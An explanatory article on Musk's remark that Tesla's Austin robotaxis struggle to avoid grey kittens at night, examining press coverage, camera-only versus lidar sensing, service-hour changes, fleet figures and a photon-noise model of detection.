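# Tesla's robotaxis and the problem of seeing small animals at night

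## What Musk said, and how the cars see the road

Robotaxi, which Tesla opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, is a paid ride service that uses self-driving cars. Late on Friday 2 October 2026, the service's X account announced that it would take riders until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, reposted the announcement and added that the main problem the company was trying to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night. His remark bears on an old dispute about how driverless cars should sense the road. Tesla's cars use only cameras. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves.

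### The post

*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the electric-vehicle site Electrek, embeds Musk's full three-sentence post. Musk gave the change of hours, then said "the main thing we're trying to solve" is how to keep the cars from hitting pets that are "hard to see at night". He gave an example: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

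Some reports date this post to Friday and others to Saturday 3 October. Both are right. Based on the post's ID number, which X generates from the time of posting, it went up at 11:27 p.m. on Friday in Austin, when it was already Saturday in New York.

Musk mentioned the new hours and the pets side by side, but did not quite write that pets are the reason the service closes at 11 p.m. rather than later. Lambert read the post that way, which is the natural reading. Musk did not mention cameras, report that a Tesla had struck an animal, or suggest that lidar would help. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter told readers of the car site Motor1 that the holdup "isn't weather or traffic", but that was Potter's interpretation, since Musk had ruled out neither.

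In early October the sun sets in Austin shortly after 7 p.m., so the street is as dark at 10 p.m. as at 11. *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) takes this point from Lambert and uses it to question whether Musk was being honest about his reason for the closing time. Musk may still have been honest. Tesla evidently accepts some driving in the dark, since the cars were already running for nearly three hours after sunset, but a later closing time adds more of it, and more chances of meeting an animal. Either way, the phrase "not running at night" in Lambert's title is an exaggeration.

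### How pets became a "cat problem"

Lambert's article, published the next morning, treated the remark about pets as one about equipment. Lambert wrote that the cars have a hard time seeing pets in the dark, and that this is a "textbook weakness of cameras" that lidar and radar handle. The same argument for lidar appears in most later coverage.

*האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק* (Rizman, 2026), published in the Israeli business daily Globes on 4 October, presented cats as the surprising challenge for Musk's autonomous taxi. *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026), published the same day, strengthened the claim from "hard to see" to "cannot reliably see", which describes a failure rate, although Musk had not given one.

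Coverage in other languages changed the remark further. The French site Linternaute ran *Elon Musk dit que Tesla travaille à empêcher les robotaxis de renverser* (2026) on 6 October with a summary in which Musk calls stray and domestic animals one of the biggest problems for autonomous vehicles in general, whereas he had written about what "we", meaning Tesla, were trying to solve. On the programmers' site Developpez.com, the headline of *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robotaxis de Tesla ont un « problème »* put "problem with cats" in quotation marks, although the phrase does not appear in Musk's post. In Russia, the title of Nazarov's *Черные коты против беспилотных авто*, published on 12 October, changed the kittens to black cats. By 24 October, Qué!'s *Robotaxi Tesla gatos* (2026) was telling Spanish readers that the grey cats were a meme.

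What the reporters added is partly sound. If a car senses the road only with cameras, anything that is hard for the car to see is hard for its cameras to see, whether or not Musk used the word "camera". Potter also mentions that Tesla's vehicle manuals reportedly warn that dim roads can degrade the cameras' images.

Musk had commented on cats and driverless cars before, after a Waymo car killed a grey tabby named KitKat in 2025. He replied to a post that put the number of cats hit by cars in the United States at 5.4 million a year and, The Independent reported, predicted that "many pets will be saved" by autonomous driving. Ten days after the kitten post, he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers". Price (2026) reported this on 12 October in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*, along with Musk's promotion of a Robotaxi update for detecting animals at night.

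### The remark about the "photon count"

Potter quotes Musk as also saying that week that when "the AI is doing the photon count", visible-light cameras "can see very well in the dark". According to Nazarov, Musk was replying to a comment under the post about pets. Neither reporter gives the date of the reply, but it must have come after the post and before Potter's article went online in the early hours of 6 October.

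Musk uses "photon counting" to mean feeding the camera sensor's unprocessed light readings to the neural network, the trained program that interprets them. The reply is hard to reconcile with the post above it, because if the cameras see very well in the dark, a grey kitten should not be the main problem left to solve. Potter reads the sentence as a description of what Musk thinks the software could achieve under ideal conditions, not of how the Austin cars run today. That reading is charitable, since Musk wrote in the present tense. He may also have meant that the method works well for most things on a dark road, and that a small animal with almost no contrast is one of the remaining problems.

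### Robotaxi, FSD (Supervised) and operating conditions

Most of Robotaxi's first riders in June 2025 were investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited. Fortune (2025) described the technology at launch as an "unsupervised" version of software that Tesla already sold to car owners. The first cars were essentially ordinary Model Ys, the company's mass-market crossover. Since September 2026, the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, has also carried passengers in Austin. According to Popa, the Austin fleet had only about 17 cars in August, and they ran without safety monitors, the Tesla employees who had ridden along at the start.

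The software for car owners is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for what the car does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 and puts this arrangement at Level 2. A Level 4 car does all the driving within stated limits and needs no human to step in. Tesla also carries some passengers in cars running FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver, and Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Service Animal Policy* places those rides at Level 2.

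If the software misses the kitten, a driver using FSD (Supervised) who spots it can still brake, but a driverless Robotaxi has no such backup.

Reports on the remark often discussed the two systems together. Popa tied it to a European Union vote, due on 6 October, on approving FSD (Supervised) across the bloc, but noted that this is not the self-driving system used in Austin, though the cameras are the same. Potter distinguished the systems less carefully. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility with Full Self-Driving, and Potter wrote that this "overlaps directly" with the trouble Musk described. Both involve cameras in bad light, but the cars under investigation are customers' cars, with a human at the wheel who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

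A driverless service also has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, hours and weather conditions in which the company lets its cars run. A company that knows of a weakness can narrow these conditions while it works on a repair, for instance by keeping the cars off certain roads, parking them in heavy rain or ending service earlier. Austin's closing time is one such limit. The service there ran until midnight when it opened, and its closing time has since moved both earlier and later. Waymo's driverless cars, which number roughly 4,000 by Popa's count, run around the clock.

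### What a camera, a lidar and a radar measure

A camera's lens projects an image of the street onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel records how much light reaches it during a short exposure. The readings show which direction the light came from but not how far away an object is, so software has to work out distance from clues such as the object's apparent size, the point where it meets the road and the way it shifts as the car moves. Lambert calls the camera a passive sensor because it works with whatever light bounces off an object. At night, that light comes from street lamps and the car's headlights. An object stands out by its contrast, which is the difference in brightness between the object and its background, as a share of the background's brightness. When grey fur and grey tarmac reflect nearly the same share of the light, the contrast is close to zero.

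A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its return. If the round trip takes time $t$ and light travels at speed $c$, the object is at distance $d = ct/2$; for something 30 metres away, $t$ is about 200 billionths of a second. The lidar repeats this in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which an animal on the road is a small bump above a flat surface. The bump appears even if the animal is exactly the same shade as the tarmac, and lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Tangermann was too confident in concluding that lidar and radar could "certainly" pick up kittens of any shade, because a small body far ahead catches only a few pulses, and Waymo's cars, which have both sensors, have hit cats.

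Radar times echoes in the same way, using radio waves, and it also measures speed. Waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency, and the size of the shift gives the closing speed. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, an object closing at 10 metres per second shifts the echo by about 5 kilohertz. Radar works equally well in the dark, but it detects shapes in much less detail than lidar, and a small, soft animal returns a weak echo.

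Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. According to Popa, the company dropped radar in 2021 and short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and has never shipped a car with lidar. It also does without detailed maps of local roads, which its rivals use, as Fortune (2025) noted a month before the launch. Musk has long said that lidar is unnecessary, and more recently that extra sensors make a car less safe because their readings can conflict. Waymo's sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* compares the two designs on a wet, dark street, where a Waymo builds a detailed 3D model from its laser and radar returns and a Cybercab in the next lane uses a neural network to interpret video from its eight cameras.

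### From a reading to the brakes

Whichever sensors a car uses, its software has to turn their readings into movement many times a second. A neural network trained on a very large number of examples first detects objects in the readings and estimates what each one is, where it is and how big it is. Each detection comes with a degree of confidence, and the designers choose how much is enough for the car to act. Too low a threshold makes the car brake for shadows and plastic bags with traffic behind it, while too high a threshold lets it drive on towards a kitten that the network half recognised. The software then links detections from one moment to the next, giving more weight to a faint grey patch that keeps appearing in a consistent place and less to a flicker in a single frame. This tracking also gives the object's speed and direction, which the software uses to predict where it will be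 in a second or two. The planner selects a path and a speed that avoid the predicted position, and the controller turns these into steering and braking. Some designs keep the stages in separate programs, while others train one network to do most of them together. At 30 miles per hour, a half-second delay at any stage means the car travels nearly 7 metres further before it begins to brake. Nazarov adds the case of a pet that darts out from between parked cars, where neither the cameras nor the lidar can detect it until it is almost in front of the bumper and little distance is left for braking.

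## The closing time of the Austin service, June 2025 to December 2026

Tesla had moved Austin's closing time twice before October 2026, once later and once earlier. After the change that Musk reposted on 2 October, Tesla moved it twice more within three weeks. The table assumes a 6 a.m. start throughout, and its last column is calculated from the time of sunset in Austin on each date.

| Date | Closing time | Hours open per day | From sunset to closing |
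|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | midnight | 18 | 3 h 25 min |
| 13 September 2025 | 2 a.m. | 20 | 6 h 20 min |
| about 7 August 2026 | 10 p.m. | 16 | 1 h 40 min |
| 2 October 2026 | 11 p.m. | 17 | 3 h 45 min |
| about 17 October 2026 | midnight | 18 | 5 h |
| about 23 October 2026 | 1 a.m. | 19 | 6 h 10 min |

The launch hours come from Tesla's invitation to its first riders. TweakTown's *Tesla Robotaxi service is live in Austin* gives the invitation's terms, in which Tesla also warned that the hours might change and that bad weather might limit the service. Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025) reported the extension to 2 a.m. According to Notebookcheck, Tesla's AI account on X announced the same hours for the San Francisco Bay Area that day.

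The August cut is less well documented. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, relays a 7 August post by Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely, and adds that Tesla had given no formal explanation. Later that month Tesla publicised the 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. day in a service update, and some outlets mistook it for an improvement. Schock (2026), in *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf*, wrote that Tesla had lengthened the hours, but the previous Austin hours he gave, 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., were four hours longer than the new ones. Tesla may have lengthened the day in some other cities.

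The main source for the midnight closing in October is Rockweew's *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (2026), on the Brazilian site TecStudio. A week later, Rockweew's *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (2026) reported that Tesla had moved the closing time to 1 a.m. and added the Circuit of the Americas to the service area, in time for the Formula 1 race there. It is unclear whether the 1 a.m. closing lasted beyond the race weekend. No outlet seems to have reported a later closing time by early December.

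At the end of August, Schock gave the same 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. hours for Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa, Orlando and the Bay Area, and the October reports mention later hours only for Austin. In November Tesla expanded to new cities rather than extending its hours. It opened in Fort Worth at 6 a.m. on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), and in San Antonio a week later, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026).

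### Elluswamy's forecast

On 4 September, the day after the first public Cybercab rides, an X user asked for late-night rides. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that the next piece of technology planned for v15, the coming version of the driving software, would allow 24-hour service. Basenor's *Tesla Drops Cybercab Tutorial Video as Austin Rides Go Live* (2026) gives the timing as the "next month or so". *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (AI唱反调, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, notes that Elluswamy did not name the technology or any city, or say whether he meant the Cybercab, the Model Y or both.

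Elluswamy's forecast pointed to round-the-clock service in early October, or some time in November if "or so" is read generously. In early October the Austin cars were running 17 hours a day. The longest day reported since is 19 hours, with the service closed from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. Elluswamy was right that the hours would grow, but the service was still not running around the clock by early December. AI唱反调 had warned readers that the forecast was a reply to a user, not an official announcement, and that Tesla often misses its dates. Musk's post about pets, four weeks after the forecast, may be the closest thing to an explanation of the delay.

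### When the safety monitors left

The hours in the table cover the whole service, which had a safety monitor in the car for most of its history. AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* describes a launch with about ten Model Ys, each with a monitor. The monitors normally sat in the front passenger seat, but when Tesla added freeways to the routes in 2025, they moved to the driver's seat for those stretches. All the late-night rides of autumn 2025 therefore had a human on board who could step in.

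Tesla gave its first Austin rides without safety monitors on 22 January 2026, in what Elluswamy called "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* reports that these cars typically stopped in mid-afternoon, well before the 2 a.m. closing time, until 4 May, when they first ran in the evening. In Dallas and Houston, Tesla had run cars without monitors in the evening since opening there in April.

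On 3 June Tesla announced that its unsupervised cars now covered the whole Austin metropolitan area (Reuters, *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin*, 2026). That claim does not establish how late the cars drove or whether any monitored cars remained. According to Popa, the Austin cars were running without monitors by August.

It is therefore uncertain how much night driving the driverless cars lost in the August cut. If they had been stopping well before 2 a.m. over the summer, their hours in Austin may never have shrunk. Their stopping time would have moved from mid-afternoon to the evening in May, to 10 p.m. by August and to 1 a.m. in October, while the overall service's closing time moved earlier and then later again.

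### What the fleet figures count

Published figures for the Tesla fleet in late summer 2026 range from 17 cars to 420. The 17 were Austin's driverless cars in August, and Popa described the fleet as "down to" that number. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the Austin fleet at more than 40 cars in April, with only about a dozen fully driverless. The Austin fleet therefore shrank by more than half between April and August, while the number of driverless cars rose slightly.

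The Texas Tribune reported on 3 September that Tesla had more than 200 unsupervised cars in six cities in Texas and Florida, based on counts by the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker. AI唱反调 says about 200 cars were qualified to run without supervision, and cites a community estimate that only about 85 were in active commercial use nationwide. On 2 September, the Texas state register listed 420 autonomous Teslas, of which 375 were Model Ys and 45 were Cybercabs. Some of these may have been working in Dallas or Houston, or not carrying passengers. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla had not disclosed how many Cybercabs were in operation.

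Mileage gives a rough check on the number of cars. On the July earnings call, Elluswamy put the unsupervised total at just over 380,000 miles. On 3 September, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that it had reached 1 million. That is an increase of about 100,000 miles a week. With 85 cars, each would have driven about 170 miles a day, which is plausible for a taxi. With 200 cars, the average would have been only 75 miles a day, and many of the cars were probably idle or lightly used.

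By mid-October, Rockweew put the fleet at 300, and DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (2026), a machine-written brief, put it at more than 300. Neither makes clear whether the figure is for Austin alone. According to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), Tesla reported 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week to 18 October, up 30% on the week before. That would take about 3,700 miles a day from each of 17 cars, but only about 210 from each of 300, or an average of 12 miles per hour over a 17-hour day, including stops. Austin's fleet must therefore have grown from a couple of dozen cars to hundreds in about two months. Growth elsewhere was slower, judging by the 34 cars that Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) counted across the enlarged Houston area.

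### Does the pet explanation fit?

The October extensions fit Musk's explanation fairly well. If the software was getting better at detecting small animals, Tesla would probably extend its hours in steps and watch the results. By 12 October Musk was promoting an update for detecting animals at night, and about five days later Tesla moved the closing time to midnight.

The August cut is harder to explain this way, because a camera that could miss a grey kitten in August could also have missed one in July, and Tesla did not connect the cut with animals at the time. The best argument for a connection is that nobody in the car could brake for a cat the software missed once the monitors were gone. That would be a sensible reason to close earlier, but nobody at Tesla has given it.

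A closing time also only loosely controls how many animals the cars meet in the dark. That number depends on the miles driven without daylight, which vary with the season and the size of the fleet as well as the timetable. With closing fixed at 10 p.m., the evening's driving after sunset grew from 1 hour 40 minutes in early August to 2 hours 45 minutes by 2 October as the days shortened. The 6 a.m. start added nearly an hour of driving before sunrise in August and almost an hour and a half in October.

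The growth of the fleet had a much larger effect. If the 438,000 Austin miles were spread evenly over the day, about 100,000 of them fell between sunset and closing. Tesla's driverless cars had averaged that many miles a week across all cities and hours between late July and early September. If Tesla was worried mainly about the total number of pets at risk, it could have limited the number of cars as well as the hours. It may instead have been considering the risk per mile, which could be higher late at night if emptier streets mean faster driving. Musk gave no figures for either the total risk or the risk per mile.

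Three weeks after Musk named pets as the main problem, the cars were running for over six hours after sunset, slightly longer than the timetable had allowed just before the August cut. Either the software improved quickly, or the problem with pets never strictly limited the hours.

### Other reasons to close early

New software is the reason with the most direct support, because Elluswamy tied overnight service to v15. It also fits Musk's account, since Tesla may have been waiting partly for better detection of animals. According to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), Elluswamy said on the July earnings call that the Robotaxi fleet was already running early builds of v15 with about 40% of the planned improvements. AI唱反调 adds that Tesla merges the rest as each part matures. Small extensions of the service hours would fit that gradual approach, although Tesla has not linked any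 of them to a particular release.

Staffing looks like the more likely reason for the August cut. According to Basenor, Tesla was still sending out human-monitored cars late at night, and Whole Mars Catalog called it a "major buzzkill" to book a driverless ride and get one of them. Closing at 10 p.m. would end such rides. However, the same article says Austin had had no safety drivers since 4 June, which would leave no monitored cars there to withdraw in August. The fleet counts still support the staffing explanation, because a change from more than 40 cars, about a dozen of them driverless, to 17 driverless cars suggests that the monitored cars were withdrawn. Driverless cars also need staff, such as those who take riders' calls, and a shorter day needs fewer shifts, but there is no sign that Tesla was short of these staff.

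Charging is a weaker explanation for the closing time. Tesla's charging team had begun using public fast chargers at night, when other drivers need them least, and Tesla was building charging depots for Robotaxi. AI唱反调 reads this as preparation for night service, though cars can't carry passengers while they charge. A Model Y can drive about 300 miles on a full battery, so a car driving 210 miles a day needs roughly one charge a day, and a fast charger can do most of that in under an hour. The cars could take turns charging while the others kept working. A shortage of chargers might still take many cars off the road at once, but no report describes such a shortage.

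Low demand is an unlikely reason for the 10 p.m. closing, because people are still coming home from restaurants and bars then. Reuters reported in June that Austin customers sometimes waited more than 30 minutes, which suggests too few cars rather than too few riders. Adding hundreds of cars made longer hours easier to serve. Demand helps explain the last extension, to 1 a.m., because Tesla made it just as the Formula 1 crowds arrived and opened the circuit to its cars at the same time.

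Tesla might also have cut the hours because something went wrong, but no reported crash explains the timing, and in July Elluswamy had called the fleet's safety record impeccable. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride*, collected botched pickups and drop-offs in Texas, including one in which the car left a rider three miles from his destination. These were routing and service failures, which driving in daylight would not prevent, and the article appeared more than two weeks after the cut.

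On this evidence, Tesla probably dropped the late hours in August along with the last monitored cars, then restored most of those hours in October as it gained confidence in the software and had more cars available. The risk to pets may well have been among the things it checked before each change.

### What idle night hours cost

Some of the cost of a robotaxi runs on whether or not the car is moving: the price of the car, the insurance, the depot. If these fixed costs come to $F$ per day, the car is in service for $h$ hours and it averages $s$ miles in each hour, then the cost per mile is

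$$c = \frac{F}{hs} + v,$$

where $v$ covers what each extra mile costs in electricity, tyres and wear. A longer day lowers the first term and leaves the second alone.

Suppose the fixed costs are $48 a day, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and the car averages the 12 miles per hour worked out above. In a 16-hour day it drives 192 miles, so the fixed cost is 25 cents a mile. It falls to 21 cents in a 19-hour day and just under 17 cents in a 24-hour day. These differences matter to Tesla because its chief executive has put the Cybercab's average operating cost at around 20 cents a mile, as Teslarati reports.

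AI唱反调 calculates that going from 16 hours to 24 adds 50% to the fleet's theoretical capacity, but the gain in practice is smaller. If the car is only half as busy in the eight added hours, it drives 240 miles instead of 288 and the fixed cost per mile is 20 cents. Empty miles earn nothing, so a car that circles all night waiting for passengers can lower its cost per mile and still lose money. A car that drives more each day also wears out sooner, so part of its purchase price belongs in $v$.

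For now Tesla loses little by closing early. Musk has said that the Cybercab will not bring in substantial revenue before 2027, and a few hundred cars idle overnight make no visible difference to a company of Tesla's size. The loss would be larger if Tesla reached Musk's eventual target of two million Cybercabs on American roads, which Kothari treats with scepticism in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Closing from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. would then leave two million cars idle for about a fifth of each day.

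## A grey kitten on a grey road: why a camera can miss it

Musk's example of a grey kitten on grey tarmac is specific enough to test with arithmetic. The camera has to collect enough light to distinguish the kitten from the road while the car still has room to stop. Tesla has published no figures for this, so the kitten's size, its contrast and the light levels below are illustrative. They can show what makes the kitten harder or easier to detect, but not how often a Tesla fails to detect one.

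### How far ahead the car has to detect it

A car moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during the delay $t$ before its brakes act, and a further $v^2/2a$ while it slows at a rate $a$. Its stopping distance is therefore

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 metres per second, a car travels 7.8 metres during a half-second delay. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, takes about another 20 metres, so the car needs about 28 metres to stop.

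Seen side-on at that distance, a kitten 15 centimetres high and 30 centimetres long spans 0.31 degrees by 0.61 degrees, slightly wider than the full moon and a little over half as high. In a camera with 30 pixels per degree, it covers about 9 pixels by 18, or roughly 170 pixels if it fills the rectangle. A 5-megapixel frame has room for about 32,000 patches of that size.

### How much light it takes

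Light reaches each pixel as separate photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average during an exposure, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. With 100 photons the variation is 10%, and with 10 photons it is 32%. If a kitten's brightness differs from the road's by only 5%, that difference is smaller than the noise in any single pixel, so the software can find the kitten only by combining many pixels.

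The University of Trieste's *Rose Model*, a lecture on medical imaging, sets out the calculation for a detail of any kind. Suppose the kitten covers $A$ pixels, the surrounding road gives $N$ photons per pixel, and the contrast is $C$. The kitten then sends $ANC$ photons more, or fewer, than a patch of road of the same size. That difference is the signal. The patch of road gives $AN$ photons on average, with a random variation of $\sqrt{AN}$. If this is the only noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is

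$$\text{SNR} = \frac{ANC}{\sqrt{AN}} = C\sqrt{AN}.$$

For 170 pixels and 5% contrast, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.5 at 100 photons per pixel and about 2 at 10 photons. Lambert described Musk's kitten as a problem of low light and low contrast together. Contrast matters more in the formula, because halving it lowers the ratio as much as cutting the light to a quarter.

Ten photons per pixel is plausible for an ordinary dark city street, and 100 for a bright one. If a street lamp casts 10 lux on tarmac that reflects a tenth of the light, a camera with an f/2 lens, an exposure of a sixtieth of a second and pixels 3 thousandths of a millimetre across would receive about 35 photons per pixel, before the windscreen and the sensor's colour filters remove perhaps half of them or more. Many residential streets are several times dimmer.

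### Where the threshold of 5 comes from

A ratio of about 5 is the customary threshold for reliable detection. Albert Rose, a physicist who developed television camera tubes at the American company RCA, estimated in the 1940s that a viewer needs this ratio to pick out a spot in a grainy picture. He was working out how far the randomness of light limits both cameras and the human eye.

The threshold has to be that high because noise in any of a frame's 32,000 patches can look like a kitten. If the software flagged every patch more than 2 units of noise brighter than the road, noise would produce about 730 false detections per frame. With a threshold of 5, noise would produce about one every 110 frames. At that threshold, the software would detect a kitten with a true ratio of 6.5 in 93% of frames, but one with a true ratio of 2 in fewer than one frame in 500.

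The threshold of five is a rule of thumb, and software can manage with less if the spot's location is already known. But Rose's model assumes that the observer also knows the spot's size and shape, and a kitten may be sitting, crouching or half hidden by a kerb. Solving the formula for contrast gives the minimum needed to reach the threshold at 28 metres, which is just under 4% on the bright street and 12% on the dark one.

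### What a lower speed does

At 25 miles per hour the car stops in about 16 metres instead of 28. It can therefore detect the kitten from 1.75 times closer and still stop in time. At that distance the kitten looks 1.75 times as wide and as high, so it covers about three times as many pixels. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the extra pixels alone raise it by a factor of 1.75.

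If the headlights are the only source of light, the kitten also gets brighter as the car approaches. The light falling on it grows with the inverse square of the distance, so each pixel receives about three times as many photons, which raises the ratio by another factor of 1.75. Together the two effects roughly triple the ratio. Under street lamps the kitten doesn't get brighter, because their light doesn't depend on where the car is.

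The table starts from the dark street, with 10 photons per pixel at 28 metres, and holds the contrast at 5%.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Pixels on the kitten | Ratio, headlights only | Ratio, street lamps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 520 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 35 mph | 28 m | 170 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 45 mph | 44 m | 70 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If the ratio is below 5 at the stopping distance, the car still detects the kitten, but too late to stop. With headlights only, the ratio reaches 5 when the kitten is 18 metres away. A car doing 35 miles per hour would have about 10 metres left to brake after the delay, and would hit the kitten at roughly 25. Under street lamps, the ratio reaches 5 only at 11.5 metres, and the car would still be doing more than 30 when it hit the kitten.

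At 20 miles per hour a car can stop in 11 metres, which is short enough to save the kitten in either light. A company worried about small animals could therefore slow its cars on dark streets instead of taking them off the road at a fixed hour. Tesla has not said whether it has tried this.

### Tesla's cameras

Tesla does not publish full specifications for its cameras, so most of what outsiders know comes from owners who take the cars or their software apart. Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* compares the last two generations of cameras. Hardware 3 cars have 1.2-megapixel sensors (1280 by 960 pixels), while Hardware 4 cars, which Tesla also calls AI4, have sensors of about 5 megapixels (2896 by 1876). The older cars have three front cameras behind the windscreen, and the newer ones have two.

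The model of the newer sensor is less certain. A hacker who posts as greentheonly found the name IMX963 in Tesla's firmware, but Electrek's table lists a different Sony part, the IMX490, as an estimate. Sony's product flyer, *IMX490*, lists the same 2896 by 1876 pixels. The two sensors may be closely related, or the table may repeat Sony's figures.

Thirty pixels per degree is a fair middle value for such a camera. WikiChip, a reference site on computer chips, lists the main front camera's view as 50 degrees wide and the wide-angle camera's as 120 degrees. At 2,896 pixels across, that works out to about 58 pixels per degree for the main camera and 24 for the wide-angle one.

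In the main camera, the kitten would cover about 630 pixels at 28 metres. The ratio would nearly double if each pixel still received as many photons, but that would take a lens opening almost twice as wide. With the same opening, the kitten's light spreads over more pixels and the ratio stays the same. The extra pixels help the software recognise a shape once there is enough light. TechInsights' *Automotive Image Sensors Walk the Tight Rope* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the industry, where demand for higher resolution pushes makers towards smaller pixels, which perform worse in the dark.

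Read noise, which comes from the sensor's own electronics, matters little. LUCID Vision Labs' *Triton 5.4 MP Model (IMX490)* lists read noise of 0.54 electrons for an industrial camera built around the Sony part, where each photon the sensor detects frees one electron. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by under 2% at 10 photons per pixel and by about 12% at one photon per pixel. If Tesla's sensor is similar, nearly all the noise in the kitten's image comes from the light itself, and neither a better chip nor Musk's photon counting can remove that noise.

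Greentheonly also found a reference to a newer sensor, the IMX00N. Electrek asks why Tesla would want it if the current cameras were good enough for a driverless car, and suggests glare, low light or resolution as the likely weakness. That inference is weak, because manufacturers also change parts to save money or secure supply.

### What the manuals warn about

Potter correctly reports that Tesla's manuals warn about dim roads. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the American Model S manual, states that low light or bad weather "can significantly degrade performance". *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the UK Model Y manual, is more specific, listing "poorly lit roadways at night" and glare from oncoming headlights among the conditions in which the features may not work as intended.

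Tesla's English-language Model S manual for the Netherlands warns that the system may not always detect or react properly to animals on the road. The corresponding page of the American manual doesn't include this warning, although it mentions debris and "rare objects" such as trailers and ramps.

These warnings cover driver assistance, not Robotaxi. They also help protect Tesla from liability, and the manual lists nearly every difficult situation without indicating which ones are common. They do show that Tesla had warned owners of the weakness in general terms, but not what it thought about its driverless cars.

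### What the simple model leaves out

The largest omission concerns contrast. Fur and tarmac that reflect the same share of light still differ in brightness if different amounts of light fall on them. Light from a headlight 65 centimetres above the ground hits the kitten's side almost squarely but only grazes the road, which at 28 metres receives about a fortieth as much light per unit of area. Rough tarmac reflects some of that light back towards the car, which narrows the gap, but a grey kitten lit only by headlights should still look brighter than the road. Street lamps have the opposite effect because they light the road from above and leave the kitten's side in shade. On a street with both, the two effects can cancel and leave almost no contrast, so Musk's example fits a partly lit city street better than a country road.

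Low-beam headlights also have a cut-off, a sharp upper edge that keeps the light out of other drivers' eyes. The cut-off matters less for a kitten than for a standing person because a kitten is so low. If the beam slopes down by 1%, its upper edge is 37 centimetres above the road at 28 metres, well over the kitten's head, and drops to the kitten's height only at 50 metres. The kitten can still be outside the beam if the road dips or the animal is off to one side.

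Glare adds stray light to the whole image. If an oncoming car's headlights add as many photons to each pixel as the road does, the contrast halves, and the kitten's ratio on the bright street falls from 6.5 to 4.6. Dirt on the windscreen makes this worse by scattering more of the light.

Motion blur depends on how the car and the kitten move. When the car drives straight at a kitten that is sitting still, the kitten's image shifts very little during an exposure of a sixtieth of a second. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the image smears across 10 pixels, more than half the kitten's length in the frame. A kitten running across the road at 5 metres per second smears across about 5 pixels. But its movement also helps reveal it, since a patch that moves across the tarmac is unlikely to be a stain or a repair.

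Fur has soft edges, and a tabby's stripes break up its outline, so the software has a less distinct shape to match. A kitten with a white chest and dark back may have little average contrast with the road and still stand out in close-up. That pattern is hard to use on the dark street because each pixel carries 32% noise.

A cat's eyes can make it much easier to detect. They shine in headlights because a reflecting layer behind the retina sends light back towards its source. The shine looks brightest from close to the headlights and appears only if the cat is facing the car. Tesla's *Cameras*, a page of the Model Y manual, lists two cameras at the top of the windscreen, roughly a metre from the headlights, and one on the front bumper, closer to headlight height.

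A camera can make a faint kitten easier to detect by averaging several frames. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of frames, so a ratio of 2 reaches 5 after six or seven. At 30 frames a second that takes about a fifth of a second, during which a car at 35 miles per hour covers a little over 3 metres. The software has to line the frames up correctly while the car moves, and it has to start from slightly further away, where the kitten is fainter. Even so, a grey kitten on a dark street is just within the limit of what a camera can detect, and much depends on the software.

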